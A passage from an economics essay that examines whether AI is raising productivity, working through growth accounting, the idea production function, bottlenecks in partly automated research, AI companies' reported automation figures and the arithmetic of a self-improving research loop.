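Data centres can also add to GDP once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used rack could earn $6.6 to $10.1 million a year at list prices, so sales of computing could soon add as much to GDP as the building boom. That depends on their assumption that final users buy most of the output. A household's chatbot subscription and a foreign firm's cloud bill add to GDP directly, and so does computing that a lab uses for research. A car maker's subscription is a cost of making cars, so it raises GDP only if the car maker produces more or better cars with the same people and machines. There are no good data on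 the share of output that goes to final users.

An imported server therefore adds nothing to GDP on the day it arrives, but it adds to the capital stock, so it lowers measured TFP until it produces something. If new data centres raised capital growth by half a percentage point before they produced anything, measured TFP growth would fall by nearly 0.2 points. Once they are running, output per hour rises, and growth accounting attributes most of the gain to capital.

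### Not yet, or not measured?

Weak TFP growth could mean that AI is not yet raising productivity, or that it is but the statistics don't capture the gains. Measurement errors have always existed, so the second explanation works only if they have grown since 2022.

Unmeasured investment in reorganisation would have to rise sharply to hide much productivity growth. To conceal one point of TFP growth in a single year, firms would have to increase this investment by 1 per cent of business output, on top of any return from earlier reorganisation. Businesses produce about 77 per cent of GDP, so the increase would be roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with about 4 per cent for all recorded investment in information-processing equipment and software. An increase of that size should be visible in firms' spending on training, consultants and internal projects, but nobody collects those figures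 across the economy.

The J-curve also predicts that measured productivity will first dip in the industries that are reorganising most around AI and then rise faster there than elsewhere, with the earliest adopters leading. If AI has had little effect so far, there should be no such dip, and any later gains should follow new adoption and better models.

The most direct evidence would come from work with countable output, such as insurance claims settled or support calls resolved. If firms that use AI complete many more claims per hour with no loss of quality, while the official figures for their industry stay flat, the statistics are probably missing something. If staff draft letters twice as fast but settle no more claims, a weak link elsewhere in the process is limiting output, and the official figures correctly exclude the gain in drafting speed.

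Measuring the value of free services requires other evidence, such as time-use diaries or surveys of how much people would need to be paid to give up a chatbot. Large amounts would show that AI makes people better off in ways that GDP doesn't include, but not that businesses produce more per hour.

Economists faced the same question about computers. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers did not show up in the productivity statistics, and by Highfill and Samuels's count it took about 13 years for a consensus to form that computers were contributing a great deal. By then the Bureau of Economic Analysis had begun counting software as investment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had improved how it measured computer prices. Firms had also started to make and buy far more computers, so both explanations had been partly right.

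The aggregate figures could take years to show whether the United States has entered a period of fast productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. On data to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that the country is in a fast period at 57 per cent using output per hour and 21 per cent using utilisation-adjusted TFP. When the economists ran the model on data ending in 1997, with the computer boom already under way, the probabilities were rising and output per hour again gave the higher one, but they still did not show with any certainty that a boom had begun.

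## Research as the source of productivity growth

Growth accounting measures how fast A grew, but not why it grew. Some of the growth comes from rearranging shifts, or from workers moving to better-run firms. But most economists who study long-run growth think the largest role belongs to research, the time people spend looking for better products and methods.

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A folding machine can be in only one laundry at a time, but every laundry in the world can use a better way of folding. A single discovery can raise A for everyone, so the total number of researchers matters, not the number per laundry.

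The idea production function puts the search into an equation:

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of full-time researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much more is found when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 0.75, ten researchers find 5.6 times as much as one, and a hundred find 32 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 2.4, then once A has doubled, the same team raises it only about a fifth as fast as before.

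### More researchers, or ever more researchers

Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect sets β to zero. The growth of A then depends only on the number of researchers, so a constant number of them produces constant growth. If λ is 1 and a country doubles its researchers, TFP growth doubles permanently, which economists call a growth effect. The example Haskel quotes, in which cognitive labour becomes 20 per cent more productive and growth rises permanently from 2 to 2.4 per cent, depends on this assumption.

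Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the assumption conflicts with the history of industrialised countries. The number of Americans working in research rose greatly over the twentieth century, yet growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. Jones modified Romer's model so that, in the notation used here, β is above zero, which completely changes the long-run result.

The growth of A can hold steady only if R^λ × A^(−β) holds steady. The first part rises at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of A. The two must cancel, which gives

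long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Long-run growth in A depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubles its researchers once, and their number then grows at the old rate, A grows faster at first. But each further percentage increase in A takes more research as A rises, so growth gradually falls back to its old rate. The lasting result is a level effect, with A at 2^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviewed later models and found that in some a larger population raises the long-run growth rate, while in others it raises only the long-run level of income.

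With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the 20 per cent improvement in Haskel's example would raise TFP growth by 15 per cent at first and eventually make TFP 6 per cent higher. In the version without diminishing returns, TFP growth would be 0.4 percentage points higher, so the gain in TFP would exceed 6 per cent within fifteen years and keep growing.

Jones's result also implies that growth without AI could slow. Research effort can outgrow the population only while a rising share of people become researchers or researchers become better educated, and neither can continue for ever. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report a later calculation by Jones that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent a year at which US incomes have grown over the past 75 years. If the other sources run out, growth would fall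 to 0.3 per cent a year, or less if the population stops growing. A forecast that adds AI's contribution to a steady 1.25 per cent therefore assumes that something will sustain that rate, but some of AI's contribution might be needed just to do so.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

No statistic measures λ or β directly. The best-known attempt to estimate β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A laboratory that spends $30 million when that wage is $150,000 therefore counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment.

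Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

If researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, then β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, and the research needed to sustain that growth rose by nearly 7 per cent a year, so β for chips is about 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, but TFP did not grow any faster, and Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1.

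Ideas are getting harder to find in both computing and the economy as a whole, but the returns to research differ greatly. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises transistors per chip by about 5 per cent but total factor productivity (TFP) by only a third of a per cent. Applying the returns from computing to the whole economy would overstate the effect of extra research about fifteen-fold.

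When Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 0.75, their estimate of β falls from 3.1 to 2.4, because duplication now explains part of the decline in research productivity. The ratio λ/β barely changes, from 0.32 to 0.31. Because research effort and TFP have both grown fairly steadily, historical data constrain the ratio fairly well but constrain λ and β individually very little.

Almeida and colleagues describe two studies that reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Klüppel and Knott, using a more direct measure of research productivity, found that past knowledge makes new knowledge slightly easier to find (β between −0.02 and −0.24). They agree that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspect that firms have handed too much research to universities and manage the rest less well than they used to. Ang and Madsen, using data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010,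 put β at about 0.02. They attribute the lack of faster growth to the added researchers spreading across a growing number of products, which has kept the research behind each product about the same.

Either of these would turn the level effect back into something close to a growth effect. On Ang and Madsen's account, a tenfold rise in research with no increase in the number of products would raise growth almost permanently. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues is the more cautious basis for a forecast about AI, and their pattern is hard to dismiss because it appeared in every industry they studied. But the objection to their estimate is about why research productivity fell, and a falling ratio of growth to researchers can't settle that by itself.

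### Ten times as much research

Suppose research effort has been growing at 4 per cent a year, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so TFP grows at 0.3125 × 4, or 1.25 per cent. Research effort then jumps tenfold overnight and continues to grow at 4 per cent.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth (% a year) | Speed-up | TFP compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 times | the same |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.4 times | 23% higher |
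| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6 times | 39% higher |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.8 times | 60% higher |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.2 times | 89% higher |
| Long run | 1.25 | none | 105% higher |

Because some research is duplicated, the tenfold rise in research effort makes TFP grow only 5.6 times as fast at first. After ten years TFP is 57 per cent above its starting level instead of 13 per cent, so growth has averaged 3.6 times its normal rate. TFP is then 39 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which makes research 2.2 times as hard and reduces the speed-up to 2.6. In the long run TFP is about twice as high as it would otherwise have been and grows at its old rate.

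The claim that ten times as much research means ten times as much progress therefore overstates progress by a factor of nearly two at the start and nearly three over a decade, and is almost entirely wrong in the long run. Keeping TFP growth at ten times its old rate would require research effort to jump 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year for as long as the acceleration lasted.

Historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so λ itself could be quite different. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.6, TFP rises by 39 per cent in the first decade. If λ is 1 and β is 3.2, it rises by 74 per cent. The eventual gain is the same in every case, so λ determines how quickly it arrives.

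AI researchers may duplicate each other's work less than people do, or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to research drawing in less talented people as it expanded. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, which would put λ closer to 1. But copies may also think alike. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) collects some early evidence on this. In the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 per cent. But in biology, AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led researchers to study proteins whose structure nobody had known.

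The threefold figure compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and the two groups probably differed to begin with. It also measures papers rather than ideas. This evidence is too weak to justify moving λ far in either direction.

### Research effort that multiplies every year

People who expect AI to transform research would consider a single tenfold jump modest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the point when AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, the computing power available for running AI then doubles every year, and better algorithms multiply the work done per unit of computing power by 2.5 every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Using the same λ and β, and assuming that AI's thinking can fully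 replace everything human researchers do, they find that TFP ends the decade about 50 times as high as it began. At normal growth rates, that would take more than 300 years.

The idea production function can be solved exactly, which makes their result easy to check. If g is the initial growth rate of A, and A and R both start at 1, then

(A after T years)^β = 1 + β × g × (total of R^λ over the T years)

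If R multiplies by five each year, the total of R^λ over ten years is about 145,000. Multiplying this total by 2.4 and 0.0125, adding 1 and taking the 2.4th root gives a 33-fold rise in TFP, equivalent to about 280 years of normal progress. A calculation in annual steps, with research effort already five times higher throughout the first year, gives a 49-fold rise, which is of the same order of magnitude and may be how they reached their figure.

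Their estimate that a century of progress in a decade needs a 600-fold rise in research effort holds up less well under the same check. It assumes a 21-fold jump on the first day and growth of 40 per cent a year afterwards. If effort instead grows at a steady rate from the start, the exact solution is about a 2,700-fold rise, which is still far below ten million-fold.

The equation may not hold at such speeds. Bloom and colleagues estimated β from a period in which research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year. In the scenario, it grows by 400 per cent a year. A λ of 0.75 reasonably describes what happens when a field gets twice as many researchers, but nobody has seen what happens when it gets a million times as many. Some steps in research must wait for others, so the benefit of extra researchers might shrink much faster than a constant λ implies.

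MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection themselves, in a footnote that credits Phil Trammell. They replace R^λ with the logarithm of R, scaled so that a small increase in research effort today has the same effect under both. A ten million-fold rise in research effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They accept that this version no longer clearly gives a century of progress in a decade, especially with diminishing returns. With a β of 2.4, the decade's progress falls to a 60 per cent rise in TFP, or about 38 years' worth.

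| Research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years | Rise in TFP | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays at 0.75 | 33-fold | 280 |
| Ideas arrive with the logarithm of effort | 1.6-fold | 38 |

Both versions fit the historical record because the two curves are hard to tell apart over the range of research effort that has occurred. Almost four decades of progress in one decade would still be extraordinary. But a forecast of several centuries of progress depends on an assumption about how millions of researchers can divide up a problem, and there are no data on that.

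### Why cheaper research is worth more than its share of GDP

Under Hulten's theorem, halving the cost of US research with the same technology is worth at most 1.75 per cent of GDP, half of what the country spends on research. But if laboratories keep their budgets and do twice as much research, the idea production function gives a TFP gain of 7 per cent after ten years and 24 per cent in the long run.

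The theorem is right about the saving, but it assumes that production methods in all other industries stay the same. Research changes those methods in later years.

In principle a high enough weight could capture this. But laboratories can't charge everyone who benefits from a discovery, because ideas spread. If they could, their sales would be a much larger share of GDP, and the theorem would give a much larger gain. For example, a laundry that hires a consultant to devise a better folding method pays for the consultant's time, but its competitors copy the method for free. Sales therefore reflect what research costs, which can be far less than its total value to everyone who benefits.

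The same equation gives an estimate of the gap. Raising research spending by 1 per cent for one year costs 0.035 per cent of GDP. It raises that year's TFP growth rate, otherwise 1.25 per cent, by 0.75 per cent of its value, leaving TFP about 0.0094 per cent higher. Each extra dollar adds about 27 cents to GDP in the first year. Relative to GDP, that benefit then shrinks by about 3 per cent a year, since higher TFP makes the next ideas harder to find. The added GDP covers the original dollar in about four years, and most of the benefit comes after that.

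This estimate is probably too high for any one country. It attributes all TFP growth to formal research, including the part that comes from better management, and it credits American research with growth that comes partly from foreign laboratories. Even if the benefit were half as large and lasted half as long, research would still be worth more than twice its cost, so weighting research by its cost understates the gain from making it cheaper.

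### An innovation sector and its customers

Growth accounting can include research by treating it as an industry. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, divide the economy into two sectors. The upstream sector produces commercial knowledge: software, research, designs, marketing and business processes. Much of this work happens inside firms that sell something else. The downstream sector uses this knowledge, along with workers and ordinary machines, to make the goods and services people buy.

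AI can then raise productivity in two ways. If the upstream sector becomes more efficient, the economy gains in proportion to that sector's size, which the framework labels the production effect. And because upstream products get cheaper, firms everywhere use more of them per worker, which is the use effect. In the long run, the extra growth of output per hour is

(upstream TFP growth − TFP growth elsewhere) × (upstream share of GDP + upstream capital's income share ÷ labour's share)

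Bontadini and colleagues treat the two upstream shares as equal. If each is 15 per cent, near the top of the range for rich countries, and labour's share is 65 per cent, the second bracket is 0.38. The upstream sector's TFP must then grow 2.6 points a year faster than TFP in the rest of the economy to add 1 point to the growth of output per hour. Their central estimate is that AI might add at most 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

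They expect AI to matter sooner than earlier technologies did because of these shares. In the late eighteenth century, steam engine production had a weight of only 0.2 per cent of British GDP, and steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even in 1830–60, it added only 0.29 points a year. Software, including software research, already accounts for about 6 per cent of the US business economy.

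US output per hour grew by 0.8 per cent a year between 2012 and 2017 and by 2.0 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that making and using software contributed half of the growth in each period, 0.4 points in the first and 1.0 in the second. They read this as a sign that AI already shows in the figures. But their measure includes every kind of software, from payroll systems to online shopping, and no one can say how much of it exists because of machine learning. The comparison also starts from one of the weakest periods on record. They concede that a definitive answer needs more research. A more defensible reading is that software has become a major source of US growth and AI is one reason among several.

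The comparison between the United States and Europe is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what counts as AI. Between 2015 and 2019, software contributed 0.47 points a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.2 in ten EU countries. Software's share of output is similar in both, but in Europe the industries that produce it had hardly any TFP growth, and firms increased their use of it more slowly.

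A forecast depends on the upstream sector's lead in productivity growth, which the framework cannot determine. TFP in the US software industries grew by 5.6 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024, against 0.9 per cent for business as a whole, so a lead of 2.6 points is plausible for software. That AI can bring design, marketing and laboratory research close to that pace is an assumption. Bontadini and colleagues also rely on Hulten's theorem, and explicitly leave out any revolutionary effects of AI on the process of science.

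If AI halved the cost of research worth 3.5 per cent of GDP, the growth accounting formula implies that output per hour would eventually rise by about 6 per cent. This is more than three times the direct saving of 1.75 per cent of GDP, because firms also buy more of what research produces. The idea production function gives about 40 per cent after investment has caught up. The estimates differ because growth accounting treats a firm's research as capital that belongs to the firm and loses value over time, while in the idea production function a discovery stays available to everybody, including later researchers.

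## AI that does part of the research

The idea production function measures research effort in full-time researchers. An AI system that writes code and summarises papers but cannot run a laboratory does only part of a researcher's job, so its contribution needs a separate calculation. A research project consists of many tasks, such as reading earlier work, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Suppose AI does a fraction f of these tasks, called the automated share, and people do the rest. For now, assume that f and the AI's quality are fixed, so faster research does not lead to better AI.

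### Half the tasks at infinite speed

Suppose a laboratory's researchers divide their time evenly among all the tasks. AI then takes over half the tasks and does them instantly, at no cost. The researchers move to the other half, which now gets twice as many hours. If every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the laboratory finishes twice as many projects. More AI work would not raise that number, because the researchers' half of the tasks limits it.

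If σ is 0.5, the extra AI work has some use. For example, researchers can simulate a thousand designs before building one, so each hour at the bench achieves more. The extra AI work doubles output again, to four times the original. The ceiling on research output is (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is the earlier formula with f in place of the activity's share of costs.

| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
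|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | no limit |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | no limit |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | no limit |

With λ at 0.75, four times as much research makes TFP grow 4^0.75, or about 2.8, times as fast at first, which is 3.5 per cent a year instead of 1.25. With fixed proportions, TFP grows 1.7 times as fast. The speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find. On the assumptions used for the tenfold jump, a fourfold jump in research leaves TFP 33 per cent above its starting level after ten years, compared with 13 per cent without it.

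AI can achieve most of this gain without being infinitely fast. If it supplies ten times as much work as the human researchers, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.5. The assumption that people can change tasks matters more. If the programmers whose work AI takes over can't run experiments, output only doubles at σ = 0.5 and does not rise at σ = 0.

Some models of AI in research, including that of Bazzichi and colleagues, set σ to 1, so AI can make up for any shortage of human work by doing more of its own. Even then, more research doesn't necessarily lead to bigger discoveries. Firms in their model choose between incremental ideas and riskier, more radical ones. Automation at first favours radical ideas, but under some conditions further automation pushes firms back towards incremental ones, because competitors also innovate faster and each discovery earns profits for a shorter time.

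### Bottlenecks in a research budget

The most detailed case for a low ceiling is Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He is not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear above. The paper considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines at market prices. About two thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people, and the rest buys equipment, materials and buildings.

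When some tasks become infinitely productive, the laboratory moves all its money to the others. The ceiling therefore depends on the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI has not improved. At σ = 0.5, which Benjamin Jones uses for most of his examples, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of that share. The first four rows below are his examples, and the last two apply the same formula to laboratories where half of the non-labour inputs do not improve.

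| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of budget on everything else | Ceiling on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| All non-labour inputs | 67% | 2.25 times |
| Half of them | 83% | 1.44 times |
| All of them, and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| All of them, and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 times |
| Half of them, and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 times |
| Half of them, and all human tasks | 17% | 36 times |

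Automating more research tasks therefore matters more than making machines very good at a few of them. Benjamin Jones calculates that research cannot speed up tenfold until machines take over about half of the tasks people now do, however good the machines are. If machines took over 60 per cent of the tasks, they would have to become roughly 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent only about ten times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On these assumptions, such a country would not speed research up tenfold if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside the datacenter.

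The strength of this argument depends on σ. Benjamin Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of different people to measure how well one researcher's strengths make up for another's weaknesses, so applying the result to people and machines is an extrapolation.

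He also notes that a computer takes a minute to do a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on the human eye, but science did not speed up to match. These examples are good evidence that infinite speed at a few tasks achieves little, but much weaker evidence about a technology that keeps spreading to new tasks.

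### A rising automated share

If AI's share of the tasks rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 4 to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast that could happen in AI research. It starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

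Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond any given horizon. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If AI started with half of the tasks, one doubling would take it to 80 per cent and two to 92 per cent. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 4 to about 25 and then to about 150. Two doublings take less than nine months at the recent pace. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that pace to better software and the rest to growth in the computing power used for training, so the pace would slow if computing power stopped growing.

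The 60 per cent figure is uncertain, since Tadepalli's range for the underlying parameter implies anything from 30 to 73 per cent. The 96 test tasks also don't measure how researchers spend their time, and a model that fails a task half the time has not relieved researchers of it. Still, if the automated share is rising at even half this speed, a ceiling calculated from today's share is a poor guide to the next ten years.

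A higher ceiling also does not guarantee more output. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much work as the human researchers, and its share of tasks rises from 50 to 90 per cent with no additional computers. The same amount of AI work now has to cover more tasks. Research output rises from 3.6 to 11 times its original level, well below the ceiling of 100 times. It cannot go higher, because people and AI together can do only 11 times the original amount of work. AI has to become cheaper to run, as well as more capable, before the ceiling matters.

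### Laboratories, trials and time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. In other fields, the equivalent inputs are laboratories, instruments, materials and patients. The last row of the table above shows what happens if AI does all the human work but these inputs, which take up a sixth of the budget, do not improve. The 36-fold ceiling assumes that the laboratory spends its whole budget on them, giving it six times as many. One laboratory could buy that many, but if every laboratory tried, the supply would first have to grow. With only the existing inputs, the ceiling is sixfold at σ = 0.5, and there is no gain at σ = 0.

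Some research steps are hard to speed up. A company developing a cancer drug has to identify the mutation, determine the protein's structure, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already help a great deal with the early steps, but a trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years, no matter how many researchers are available. Better analysis can still save some of that time by helping researchers choose compounds that are less likely to fail. Pure mathematics has hardly any of these constraints.

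AI research falls somewhere in between. It needs no patients, but it needs a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training runs of its models. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so for small changes, 1 per cent more research labour should produce about a third of a per cent more research. For large changes, the effect depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

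### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per researcher if the two are close substitutes, but changed the ratio little if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. This implies that the two are strong substitutes.

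Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay. With this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

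The table shows what the difference means for a company whose computing power stays the same, if labour is a third of its research costs.

| Research labour rises | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | no gain | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | no gain | 1.5 times | 10 times | 174 times |

Using other samples and methods, Whitfill and Wu got values from 0.89 to 2.77 with the first approach and from −0.77 to 0.13 with the second. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the first approach's other values, and implies a ceiling.

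Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research computing power. Their only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research computing that year was nine times its final training, although the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate of σ depends on that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

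Later work has not narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the elasticity between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes the figure from a model of the wider economy rather than from data on laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

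### What the AI companies report

Outsiders know about automation inside AI companies almost entirely through what *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls patchy, voluntary releases of information. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the figures. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of about four times. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

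In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides its work on models into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. The company used its own models to make the ratings. It put the share that Claude leads at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

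None of these figures measures research output. OpenAI's 100-fold rise is in an input, measured as a share that must have started at 1 per cent or less because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Computing power used to run coding models is also unavailable for experiments.

Code is a product of research, but much of the extra code AI writes may be worth little. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, offers a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. Useful code also has to pass through the rest of the process, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that speeding up one step of a process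 helps only until the other steps dominate the total time.

The index is closer to the automated share f, so the formula for the ceiling applies. If Claude did 26 per cent of the staff's work instantly and without supervision, and the staff moved to other tasks, their output would be multiplied by at most 1.35 at σ = 0 and 1.8 at σ = 0.5. If labour is a third of research costs, computing power is fixed and σ between labour and computing power is also 0.5, total research output would rise by only 18 per cent. The index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which is remarkable, and if the rise continued the ceiling would soon be much higher. But so far it is compatible with a modest acceleration.

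Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through higher staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If progress rises with a constant power of researchers' productivity, that power is 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.43 on Redwood's. A true fourfold gain would then make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. Both estimates depend on how well labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

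The fourfold gain is doubtful because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress.

A direct test of whether AI speeds up AI research would measure a result of that research, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, which falls roughly threefold a year. If AI made research 1.5 times as productive, and progress sped up in proportion, the requirement would fall 5.2-fold a year instead. But published estimates of the current rate, which cover different parts of the training process, range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and data on models released since 2024 are scarce. An acceleration of that size could therefore be under way without being visible in public data.

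*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies also report how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to machines rather than people. As in the whole economy, these spending shares would help show whether the tasks left to people are becoming the bottleneck. If machines' share of the budget keeps rising as AI gets cheaper, a ceiling based on AI's current tasks will probably be too low.

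## When research improves the tools that do the research

When AI research makes AI cheaper and better, the improved AI can do more of the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because progress still slows if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the researchers' ability.

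### One loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much work a given computer gets done with it. When A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers, so research effort equals computing power C times A. The idea production function becomes

growth of A = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

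A higher A speeds research up through λ, because there are more AI researchers, and slows it down through β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth is explosive if λ exceeds β, exponential if the two are equal, and slowing if λ is below β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so even a modest gap between λ and β soon matters:

| λ − β | Each doubling of A takes | The tenth doubling takes |
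|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 times as long as the last | a twelfth as long as the first |
| 0 | as long as the last | as long as the first |
| −0.4 | 1.32 times as long as the last | 12 times as long as the first |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, all of them together take about 19 months.

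In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, says researchers in the field typically expect the equation to stop fitting before A reaches infinity, because A will run into some limit. The equation can still be useful if it fits most of the way there. Ord also notes that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. Tadepalli worries instead that the equation may overstate the explosion, because adding all research into a single total implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the field's best researcher.

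### Why past growth cannot say which case holds

The table shows two imaginary countries that have had the same TFP growth for a century.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| β | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Growth of research effort, % a year | 4 | 0.83 |
| TFP growth, % a year | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| TFP growth after AI takes over all research and A doubles | 0.3 times the rate at takeover | 1.2 times the rate at takeover |

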